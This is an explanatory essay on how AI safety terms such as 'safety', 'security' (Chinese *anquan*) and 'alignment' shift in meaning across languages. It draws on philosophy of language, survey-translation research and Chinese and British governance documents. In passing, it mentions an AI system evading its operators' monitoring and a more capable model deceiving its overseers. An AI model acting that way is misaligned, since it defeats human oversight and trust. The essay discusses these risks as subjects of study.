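# Whether AI alignment terms keep their meaning across languages and cultures

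## What it means for a term to keep its meaning in translation

AI alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what some person, group or document intends or values. Most of the systems in question today are language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. They can use this ability to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. After this first stage of learning, a model will continue almost any text in almost any manner, so its developers add a further stage, called post-training, to teach it how to behave, for instance to follow instructions and turn down certain requests.

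People who debate whether AI development is going well use a few key words, chiefly "safety", "alignment", "control", "risk" and "values". Writers in English gave most of these words their technical senses, and translators had to find equivalents in other languages. A translation can be correct according to the dictionary and still give readers of the two languages different ideas, which matters when governments sign joint statements or pollsters ask the same question in several countries.

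Suppose an English-speaking engineer and a Chinese-speaking official agree, through a good interpreter, that AI must be safe. The engineer is thinking of a model that does not hurt people by accident. The official has heard *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security, and is also thinking of a model that criminals cannot steal or tamper with. A year later, the engineer's company publishes a model that causes no accidental harm but that anyone can download and alter. The official regards this as a breach of the agreement, and the engineer does not understand why. They may have meant different things by "safe", or they may have meant the same thing and the official thinks tampering is more likely than the engineer does.

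### Four ways a word can shift

A translated word can differ from the original in its extension, the set of cases it applies to. *From Text to Thought*, an article on language analysis in psychology, gives the example of Russian *ruka*, which covers both the arm and the hand.

A translation can also differ in connotation, which is what a word suggests beyond the cases it applies to. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) point out in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* that English "impressed" is plainly positive, while its usual Italian equivalent, *impressionato*, is rated more negatively.

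A word's meaning also depends on the related words it contrasts with. Languages spoken in cold climates are more likely to have separate words for ice and snow. When a speaker who has both words says "snow", the listener also learns that it isn't ice, which a single word for both would not convey.

Lastly, a word may have acquired an institutional use. Courts attach consequences to "marriage" and "murder", so a question about what these words cover can seriously affect people's lives even if it is in one sense only verbal, as the philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Verbal Disputes*. A dictionary will pair "marriage" with a foreign word even where the two countries' courts recognise different unions.

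The four overlap (*ruka* differs from "hand" in its contrasts as well as its extension), but they need different fixes. Negotiators can resolve a difference in extension by listing the cases they mean to include, but such a list won't remove an unpleasant connotation.

Exact sameness of meaning is too much to ask, even within one language. Nelson Goodman argued in 1949 that no two different expressions mean precisely the same thing. According to his criterion, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), two terms share a meaning only if they apply to the same things and the longer phrases built from them do too. "Unicorn" and "centaur" apply to the same things because both apply to nothing, but a picture of a unicorn is not a picture of a centaur. Goodman showed that for any two terms, even "bachelor" and "unmarried man", one can construct longer phrases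 that apply to different things, and he accepted that likeness of meaning therefore comes in degrees. It is thus useful to ask how far a translated term's meaning has shifted and whether the shift affects anything people want to do with the term.

### Difference of meaning and difference of opinion

Two people can share the concept of risk and disagree about how large a risk is. If one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand, the translation may still be accurate. The two people need a way to tell whether they disagree about the chance of catastrophe or mean different things by the terms.

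A rough test of whether a dispute is only about a word is to replace the word with each side's definition and see whether they still disagree. Chalmers gives a more careful version, in which a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term means. His first example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel have nothing left to dispute once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". He does go round it if the phrase means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

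In Chalmers's method of elimination, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, there was a real disagreement. Otherwise, the dispute was probably about the word. For example, people who disagree over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if the dispute is over whether Pluto is a planet, they may find nothing left to disagree about once they stop using "planet".

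One attraction of this version is that nobody has to define the term. People are often bad at saying what they mean by a word, and many words have no neat definition. The narrator of *Moby Dick* insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows as well as Linnaeus did that it has lungs and warm blood. The two disagree about how to use "fish", even though perhaps neither could define it.

The engineer and the official could try the same thing without using "safe" or *anquan*. If they agree that the published model is unlikely to hurt anyone as it stands, and agree on how many people will alter it and for what purpose, their dispute is about what the promise covered. If the official expects widespread criminal misuse and the engineer expects almost none, they disagree about what will happen, and a glossary won't resolve that. Their dispute could well be a mix of the two, and Chalmers allows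 for disputes that are partly verbal.

He also mentions the opposite case, a merely verbal *agreement*, in which people assent to the same sentence because they understand a key term differently. This may be more troublesome for international talks, because without a dispute the two sides have little reason to examine their terms.

People can apply a word to different things and still mean the same by it. For example, two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson committed murder will list different people as murderers, even if they agree on what "murderer" means. Similarly, if respondents in two countries classify different AI systems as dangerous, their words for "dangerous" don't necessarily differ in meaning. The respondents may just believe different things about the systems.

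The test may fail for words so basic that, once they are barred, the parties cannot state their disagreement at all. Chalmers imagines a language whose only moral term is "good". Its speakers could not restate a moral dispute without the word, even though the dispute might be real. The test also has trouble with words like "torture" and "terrorism", whose associations are so strong that the choice of word is itself worth arguing about. There may be no flawless test, since *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* shows that four individually plausible principles for telling genuine disputes from verbal ones are jointly incompatible. Elimination still seems hard to improve on as a first check when a disagreement might be merely verbal.

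### How researchers detect a shift

Back-translation, the oldest of the standard tools, means translating a text into another language and then independently back again. Lancaster University's *Back-translation* describes the routine for a questionnaire. A bilingual expert translates it, people from the new country criticise the result, and an independent linguist translates it back. Experts in the original country then compare the two versions, and everyone repeats the process until the meanings converge. In the classic experiment, reported in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), Brislin had 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays, across ten languages. He wanted to learn what affects the quality of a translation and how to judge whether two versions are equivalent.

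Back-translation catches plain errors well but is much weaker at catching the shift in the engineer's conversation. If one translator renders "safety" as *anquan* and another, following the same convention, renders *anquan* as "safety", the English matches the original and hides the change in what the term applies to. Researchers can also test the translated text on ordinary speakers, but they do not always do so. *Instrument translation process*, a review of 47 studies that translated research questionnaires, placed 38 of them in categories that used back-translation, including 13 in the category with no further test on speakers.

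Another approach is to ask native speakers of each language to define the term independently, then compare their definitions in a parallel glossary. This can reveal differences in what the term covers or what it is contrasted with that back-translation would miss, because no one has to translate the term into its conventional equivalent. However, the method depends on people's ability to say what they mean, and their definitions may not match how they ordinarily use the word.

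That is the reason for looking at usage directly. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Thompson and colleagues applied this idea to 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from ten language families. They took the translations from a dictionary database and the usage from each language's Wikipedia, where software had mapped every word so that words occurring in similar contexts were close together.

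They then computed a score for each meaning and each pair of languages. For example, the nearest English neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French translations of those neighbours are less similar to *beau*, the French word for "beautiful", at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. For the hundred nearest neighbours, they correlated the English similarities with the French ones, then repeated this starting from French and averaged the two correlations. They call the result semantic alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment. The score is near 1 when the two words stand in the same relations to their neighbours, and near 0 when those relations have nothing in common.

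English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged only 0.53, which gives a baseline for these scores. Against that baseline, "food" at 0.42 and "dog" at 0.37 did well across languages. "Water" scored 0.28, "move" 0.14, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. The best matches, between 0.49 and 0.84, were words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives. These words are not especially concrete, but they belong to tightly structured sets. Once two languages both count in tens, for example, their words for "five" and "ten" have little room to differ in meaning.

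Some of the gap in scores is surely noise, but noise alone should not make scores vary with culture, as these did. Thompson and colleagues compared societies on 92 non-linguistic traits and found that the more traits two societies shared, the better their words matched, even after allowing for geography and shared linguistic ancestry. Culture, history and geography together accounted for about 36% of the variation. The link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink and was not statistically reliable for words about emotion or cognition.

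The score for a single word is not very reliable. It correlated at 0.33 with human judgments of how similar 201 Dutch and English translation pairs were, and at 0.29 with judgments of 192 Japanese and English pairs, so it accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in those judgments. With averages over whole domains of vocabulary, the Dutch-English correlation rose to 0.60, which makes the broad pattern more reliable than any single score. The method also uses only text, and it combines the different senses of a word like Hungarian *hét*, which means both "seven" and "week".

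The choice of method also affects the result. Youn and colleagues had earlier compared languages by which meanings share a single word, as *ruka* means both arm and hand, and found no significant effect of culture or environment. When Thompson and colleagues applied that kind of measure to their own question, they also found no significant effect of culture. They argue that it is a poorer guide to present usage than their main measure because it ignores how often speakers use each sense. It also predicted human judgments of translatability much less well.

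Whether abstract words keep their meaning across languages less well than concrete ones is an open question, and the one most relevant to AI vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between a word's concreteness and how well its meaning carries over. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that abstract meanings varied more, using Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 speakers of those languages. If the second finding is right, words like "safety" and "control" are more likely to change meaning in translation than concrete words are. Both studies cover general vocabulary, so learning what has happened to a particular technical term requires studying that term.

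### Quine's argument, and how much sameness translation needs

Some philosophers would say it is a mistake to investigate whether two terms have the same meaning, because there is no fact about sameness of meaning to discover. The best-known argument for this view is in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". Further trials support this translation, since people assent to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is there and dissent when it isn't.

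But "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) fits the same trials, since whenever a rabbit is present, so is a stage of one. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as the one a moment ago would not settle the matter, because the local expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" might equally mean "is a stage of the same animal as". Quine argues that, with similar adjustments elsewhere, two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He concludes that there is nothing for either manual to be right or wrong about. Becoming bilingual would not help, because two bilinguals could behave identically within each language and differ only in how they pair sentences across the two.

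Quine thought translations can diverge more as sentences get further from observation. "Rabbit" leaves fairly little room for divergence, but anyone translating "Neutrinos lack mass" into the jungle language would have to coin words or stretch the meanings of existing ones. The technical sense of "alignment" is surely closer to "Neutrinos lack mass" than to "Rabbit" in this respect.

*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the objections, which largely concern what Quine counts as a fact. Noam Chomsky replied that evidence never determines a single theory in any science, yet nobody concludes that there are no tables or trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because the choice between translation manuals remains open even after someone has settled on a theory of the whole physical world. That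 answer persuades only readers who accept that all facts are physical facts, and that all facts about language are facts about behaviour. John Searle and others rejected Quine's view because it implies that speakers have no determinate knowledge of what they themselves mean.

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted some indeterminacy and thought it harmless, just as having both Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't make temperature unreal. But he thought it extended to the distinction between meaning and opinion. If someone calls emeralds "blue", an interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue", or to believe, wrongly, that emeralds are blue. Davidson held that no fact forces the choice, and that the interpreter should choose one reading and stick to it.

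Quine never said that translation is impossible in practice. Translators choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation go smoothly, and nobody today meets Chinese or English as an unknown language. The indeterminacy he describes is also, by construction, undetectable in anyone's behaviour within either language. The shift between the engineer and the official can be detected, because they disagree about a particular model on a particular day, and each could have predicted the disagreement if asked the right question beforehand. Shifts of that sort can be investigated whether or not one accepts Quine's conclusion.

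How closely a translation must match the original's meaning depends on its purpose. The University of North Dakota's *Back-Translation Guidelines* call for versions of a questionnaire that are conceptually equivalent and perform in practically the same way, with less emphasis on a linguistic match. Survey researchers have a stricter statistical standard, measurement invariance, under which people with the same attitude give the same answers whatever their language.

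There is some evidence that whole statements keep their meaning in translation better than their separate words might suggest. *Measuring the menu, not the food* describes a study of opinions about leadership among people from China, Pakistan, India, Germany, Norway and English-speaking countries. Half of the non-native English speakers answered in their native language, yet an algorithm given only the English wording of the questions predicted the pattern of answers almost perfectly. But if an algorithm can predict survey answers from the wording alone, those answers may reveal little about the people who gave them.

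An agreement between governments requires only that the parties classify the cases likely to come up in the same way, including difficult ones such as a harmless model that anyone can download and change. The parties can still attach different connotations, and even different definitions, to a term.

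## Safety and security: two words in English, often one elsewhere

English speakers usually say "safety" when harm might be accidental and "security" when somebody might cause it on purpose. A mechanic who checks an aircraft for metal fatigue works on safety, and a guard who X-rays the luggage works on security. The two jobs call for different methods. If a self-driving car misreads one road sign in a million, its makers can work out roughly how many crashes to expect. But an attacker who finds that sign can put up copies of it, and the error rate will no longer predict the number of crashes.

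People don't keep to this distinction very strictly. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, defines safety as preventing harm in general and adds only that security "often implies" an adversary, which would make security a part of safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. Their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was about attacks carried out with AI, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a report from a Tsinghua University institute. The participants signed a statement urging countries to cooperate against AI cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, which are security problems under the mechanic-and-guard rule.

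An AI system that tries to evade its operators' monitoring is even harder to classify as a safety or a security problem, because no human attacker is involved, but defending against the system is much like defending against one.

### Seven other languages

The Center for AI Policy also writes that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security, and gives Chinese as an example of one that doesn't. Dictionaries provide some support for this, since they translate both words as *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish and *bezopasnost* in Russian. But a dictionary's main entry is a poor guide to what speakers can distinguish when they need to. The nuclear industry is a better test, because it has to distinguish accidents from theft and sabotage in every language it uses.

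| Language | Everyday word or words | Nuclear safety (accidents) | Nuclear security (theft, sabotage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *sécurité*, *sûreté* | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherung* |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad nuclear* | *seguridad física nuclear* |
| Russian | *bezopasnost* | *yadernaya bezopasnost* | *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* |
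| Japanese | *anzen*, *sekyuriti* | *genshiryoku anzen* | *kaku sekyuriti* |
| Arabic | *salama*, *aman*, *amn* | *al-aman al-nawawi* | *al-amn al-nawawi* |
| Chinese | *anquan* | *he anquan* | *he anbao* |

Arabic has always had separate words for safety and security. Japanese borrowed *sekyuriti* from English, mostly for computers and guarded buildings, but calls national security *anzen hosho*, roughly "guaranteeing *anzen* (safety)". Spanish and Russian each use one word for both and add an adjective meaning "physical" to distinguish them.

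French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but different industries use them in opposite ways. French nuclear engineers call accident prevention *sûreté*, while the aviation industry calls it *sécurité* and uses *sûreté* for protection against deliberate acts such as hijacking. French speakers do distinguish the two ideas, but the word alone doesn't show which one is meant.

So the claim is too strong. Three of these seven languages have more than one everyday word, and all seven can mark the difference once an industry needs it. But seven large languages are not a fair sample of the world's thousands, so "few" might still be right as a count of everyday vocabularies. Chinese has a single everyday word, and people writing in Chinese about AI, unlike those writing about nuclear power, have mostly kept using it for both safety and security.

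### *Anquan* in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a non-binding guidance document in Chinese and English. Its Chinese title is 人工智能安全治理框架, word for word "artificial intelligence *anquan* governance framework". The official English title, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, translates *anquan* as "safety".

The framework's English title uses "safety", but its first principle is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with "equal emphasis on development and security". These phrases come almost unchanged from the *Global AI Governance Initiative* of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which the framework is meant to implement. The ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses 安全观 (an "*anquan* outlook") and 发展和安全并重 ("equal weight on development and *anquan*"). *Anquan* is also the word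 translated as "safety" in the framework's title.

"Safety" in the title associates the document with the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded the year before, and suggests that the subject is what might go wrong with the technology. "Security" in the principle suggests relations between states. Xi Jinping was already using the four adjectives for Asian diplomacy in 2014, long before anyone applied them to AI, so the translators probably reused the established English translation. The English therefore seems to cover two subjects, although the Chinese uses the same word in the title and the principle. A Chinese reader may well recognise the diplomatic formula and distinguish the two uses anyway, but the wording doesn't require it.

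The English list of "inherent safety risks" includes hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, along with theft of the model, hidden backdoors, deliberately misleading inputs, and foreign export restrictions that could cut off the supply of chips. An English-speaking engineer would call hallucination a safety problem and the next three security problems, and would probably not think of export restrictions as a property of AI at all. The framework's other list covers safety risks in AI applications, and one sentence in its item on content refers to "the safety of citizens' lives and property", "national security" and "ideological security". The standard Chinese compounds for these all end in *anquan*: 生命财产安全, 国家安全, 意识形态安全.

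Other translators chose differently. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "security" in the headline of *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) but promised a "safe, reliable, fair and transparent" environment in the text. China Daily (2024), also state-run, translated this as "secure, reliable, fair and transparent". Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, also uses "security" in its title.

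TC260's own practice is no more consistent. The committee also administers a national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its Chinese authors gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology changed "security" to "safety" in most places, reasoning that the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems and much less about sabotage. The committee thus uses "security" in the English title of a standard about what chatbots may write, although it uses "safety" for a document whose principles include a diplomatic formula. The choice between the two words in an English title is therefore weak evidence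 of what the Chinese text covers.

A third solution is to print both words. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese research institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its voluntary commitments for companies, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), carry the English title "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework". In the English text, *anquan* teams are "security and safety teams", *anquan* of data is "data security", and tests for *anquan* and reliability are "safety and reliability evaluations". The translators evidently chose one word when the context made the sense clear. Where it didn't, the translation can be clumsy, as when 安全治理 ("*anquan* governance") becomes "safety, security and governance", which lists three things instead of one.

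The network's name also changes in translation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the English name as "China AI Safety and Development Association". The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before *anquan*. The English order may have been chosen for foreign audiences, or for the acronym.

### How much the word covers

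Chinese officials use *anquan* for at least three kinds of AI problem, and the same bodies often handle all of them.

Guidelines for AI emergencies from TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity committee, closely follow China's existing procedures for cyber incidents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the September 2025 guidelines cover three types of incident: harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks. The guidelines do not cover loss of control. When the same newsletter reported a new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law, its writers translated one duty of the state as "safety/security oversight" rather than choosing one word.

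Another is the control of what models write. Under the 2025 standard, a company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample of it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard also requires engineering measures such as regular inspections for backdoors.

The third is catastrophe. The framework's second version, from September 2025, contains more than the first about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, about open models that criminals could retrain, and about human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats these additions as a significant change in what Chinese experts worry about.

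Officials stretch the word further still when they pair it with economic growth. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates a party saying, 不发展是最大的不安全, as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In that sense, a slow AI industry is itself an *anquan* problem. Officials were still pairing the two in July 2026, when a government spokesman promised faster work on an AI law that would balance development and *anquan*, according to the Chinese industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, 2026). The same issue reports that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the *anquan* of AI agents.

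### Two readings of the Chinese record

Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that Chinese scientists and officials increasingly use AI *anquan* to mean something close to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. He writes "safety/security" where he can't tell which is meant, and elsewhere infers the meaning from context. In July 2024, for example, the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appears in a passage on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. A later official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but left out catastrophic risks, while an article in the party's newspaper called for research into the safety of large general-purpose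 models.

The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks this kind of reading is too hopeful. Its researcher Alex Colville notes that the 2025 standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its 31 risks. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as undermining national unity. When Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised government policy instead.

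Colville directs his criticism mainly at a pledge on "AI safety and security" that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which Singer had cited as a sign of consensus with Western developers. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard. Colville infers from the standard that the signatories understood the pledge chiefly as a party-led effort with political security as the top priority.

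He is surely right about what the state enforces. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. The inference about the pledge is weaker, because a company can run some *anquan* tests because the regulator requires them and others because its engineers are worried. Singer and colleagues found that members of CnAISDA do both kinds of testing, checking models for outputs that China considers harmful to its image and for whether they would help a user make dangerous chemicals. The Carnegie evidence has the opposite weakness, since most of it is speeches, research papers and voluntary guidance. If the mandatory standard on agents requires companies to test for more than content and network attacks, Sheehan's reading will look much stronger.

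### From one word to no shared agenda

The breadth of *anquan* can tempt people into a much larger conclusion, which goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese has one word for safety and security.
2. People who have one word for two things have one concept of them.
3. Countries that don't share the concept of AI safety can't share an agenda for it.
4. **So** China and the English-speaking countries can't share an agenda for AI safety.

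Everyday Chinese mostly uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, though it also has *anbao* for security in the sense of guarding. More importantly, compounds can show which kind of *anquan* is meant. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the government research academy 中国信通院, contrasts the *anquan* of AI with the more traditional 网络安全 (*anquan* of networks, or cybersecurity) and 数据安全 (*anquan* of data). According to the report, the risks of AI take more varied forms than those of the older fields and are harder to test for. A Chinese reader would have no trouble following this contrast, although all three terms contain 安全.

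Having one word for both safety and security doesn't stop speakers of a language from telling the two apart. English uses "uncle" for both a mother's brother and a father's brother, where Chinese has separate words, but English speakers still understand the difference.

A better version of the premise is that vocabulary affects the distinctions people draw by habit. Chinese technical writers often divide the field differently. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, sort the risks of language models into 内生安全, for those that arise inside the model, and 应用安全, for those that arise when people use it. TC260's framework has much the same division, which doesn't match the English one between safety and security. Poisoned training data is an attack but counts as 内生安全, while a chatbot's mistaken medical advice may be an accident but can count as 应用安全. English has no settled equivalent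 for 内生安全. The Chinese title of 桂 (2024), *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*, includes the term, but the English title just has "Safety" and the English abstract has "endogenous security". These examples show a different habit of classification, and also that people can make fine distinctions within *anquan* when they want to.

Premise 3 is too strong. To share an agenda, two countries need only some problems that both want solved, however they categorise them. Chalmers's method of dropping the disputed word works well here, because we can ask about specific cases without using "safety", "security" or *anquan*. Chinese regulators and Western developers would agree that a chatbot should not explain how to make a nerve agent and that criminals should not be able to steal a model. They would disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss the democratisation of Taiwan, however many words Chinese had for safety.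 The London statement on AI-driven attacks shows that scientists from both sides can agree on cases like the first two.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Because *anquan* is a broad word, people can easily promise it without settling which kind they mean, as the engineer and the official did. The English word "safety" is somewhat loose in the same way.

The larger difference is probably institutional. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided work on the framework and already polices online content and network security. Once it took on AI, the AI rules were likely to cover both areas, and a second word for security would not have changed who wrote them.

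### The renamed British institute

The UK provides a check on this because the wording changed while the language and country stayed the same. In February 2025 its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy took the new name as a sign of a narrower focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with bias and freedom of speech explicitly excluded. It worried that nobody would examine systems that simply malfunction, and compared this to vetting the pilot but not the aeroplane.

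The usual Chinese translation of the UK AI Safety Institute's name, 人工智能安全研究所, fits its new name, the AI Security Institute, equally well. A translator who wants readers to notice the change has to include the English names or use *anbao* for "security". The British government meant the change to be noticed, so the usual translation loses something important. A translator could easily fix this by adding a sentence about what the institute no longer works on, which would give Chinese readers more information than English readers get from the new name.

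The new name could mislead an English reader. Before 2025, when its name still included "safety", the institute was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2025, after "security" had replaced "safety", it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as intended.

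## Alignment: how other languages render the word, and what AI is aligned with

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things. A mechanic aligns a car's wheels with one another, and a typist aligns text with the margin. Anyone who talks about AI alignment therefore has to say what they want to align, and with what.

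Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry behind AI alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Jha and colleagues find the earliest uses of the term "alignment" in mid-2010s work on very advanced future systems, and the phrase "AI alignment" in about 2016. Before that, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky talked about "friendly AI", according to a reader's comment on *Alignment*, a Language Log post about the word's spread. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky or someone in his circle changed the term because people took "friendly" in its ordinary sense. This is one person's recollection, though the dates fit.

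In 2022, OpenAI researchers wrote that language models were "not aligned with their users" because their answers could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. By then, people used "alignment" to discuss both chatbots that give bad answers and the possibility that a future machine might seize power.

### One request and four kinds of aligned model

Suppose a landlord tells a chatbot that his tenant is in hospital and behind with the rent, and asks for a letter giving her a week to leave. A model aligned with what the user intends will write the letter. If the local law requires a month's notice, a model aligned with the law will write a letter that gives her a month. A model with good values might try to persuade him to wait until she is out of hospital. If the model's developer has written a document telling it to leave eviction notices to lawyers, a model aligned with that document will suggest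 that he find a lawyer instead of writing the letter.

Even "what the user wants" is ambiguous. Großmann cites a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that separates a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The landlord instructed the model to give a week, but it is presumably in his interest not to lose in court, so a model that served his interests might also write the one-month letter. Someone who saw only that letter could not tell whether the model was aligned with the landlord's interests or with the law.

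Jha and colleagues divide the English uses differently, by what people are trying to align. Some researchers want a model's measurable behaviour to match what its developers intend. Others study whether AI products, in the settings where people use them, worsen social problems such as discrimination or misinformation. Still others want to make sure that the goals of systems more capable than people don't lead to a takeover.

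These aims can conflict. Almost anyone who wants reliable products will welcome a model that makes fewer things up. But someone worried about AI takeover may object unless the improvement comes with other precautions, because a model that understands its situation more accurately could also be better at deceiving the people who oversee it.

Großmann points out that "misaligned" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system departed from a target somebody had set, or that it led to harm. He imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of the time, it has done what people wanted. If transformers later cause severe harm, someone who judges by consequences could call the system misaligned in retrospect. Großmann prefers to fix the target beforehand, since otherwise almost any bad outcome can count as misalignment,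 and the claim that a system is misaligned becomes very hard to test.

### How loosely English-language papers use the word

A translation of "alignment" can't fairly be expected to be more precise than the English word. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) gives some idea of how precise the English is. It reviews research on making AI behave in socially desirable ways, starting from about 37,000 entries dated 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology. Filtering by keyword and topic left 790 papers. Three master's students then read the titles and abstracts, which narrowed the set to the 281 papers reviewed.

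The students labelled each paper with its alignment target, the behaviour the work was meant to produce. The most common label was "underspecified", given to 69 papers, or about a quarter. "Safety" came next with 62. Some of the 69 may well state a target in the body of the paper, since the students judged only titles and abstracts. But when Dönmez and Falenska read the papers on values, morals and culture closely, they found that these used "values" to mean things as different as stakeholders' priorities and patterns in a model's internal workings. *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a review of 172 papers, likewise says that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely.

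Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that, of the 94 papers they read, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant. An exception was the 2022 OpenAI paper, which said its model followed the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

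These percentages are less reliable than they look. Pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is a score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also consists of papers that cite four influential works, most of which are about training models on human feedback, so many of the papers were likely to focus on preferences. Still, both reviews found that many papers don't say what AI is to be aligned with, and the annotators may have disagreed because the papers are unclear.

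Smart and colleagues also repeat an older complaint, that researchers confuse alignment with safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the argument from safety engineering. Engineers distinguish what a system is supposed to do from the harm it might cause, including harm it might cause while doing what it is supposed to do. An ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is that it get into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement adds that it must not cross into the lane if that would force other drivers to brake or swerve hard. Khlaaf treats value alignment as an ordinary requirement, so a system can meet it and still be dangerous. For example, the chatbot that writes the landlord's one-week letter does what he intended, but the tenant suffers as a result.

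Dönmez and Falenska's figures show that a translator of "alignment" often has no single English meaning to preserve. Their study left out papers that weren't in English, so the figures don't show whether Chinese or French researchers are any more careful with the word.

### Borrowings, literal translations and explanations

Most languages have dealt with "alignment" by borrowing the English word or by reusing a word of their own for lining things up.

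| Language | Terms in use | Kind of rendering | Other uses of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *duiqi* (对齐) | literal translation | lining up text; office jargon for agreeing on a plan |
| Japanese | *araimento* (アライメント) | borrowing from English | adjusting car wheels |
| Korean | *jeongnyeol* (정렬) | literal translation | standing in rows; sorting a list |
| French | *alignement* | literal translation, from the same root | following somebody else's line |
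| Spanish | *alineación*, *alineamiento* | literal translation, from the same root | a football team's line-up; siding with a bloc |
| Russian | *vyravnivanie* | literal translation | levelling; lining up text |
| Russian | *soglasovanie* | looser translation | reaching agreement; getting a document approved |
| Arabic | *muhadha* | literal translation | lining up text |
| Arabic | *muwa'ama* | looser translation | making things compatible |

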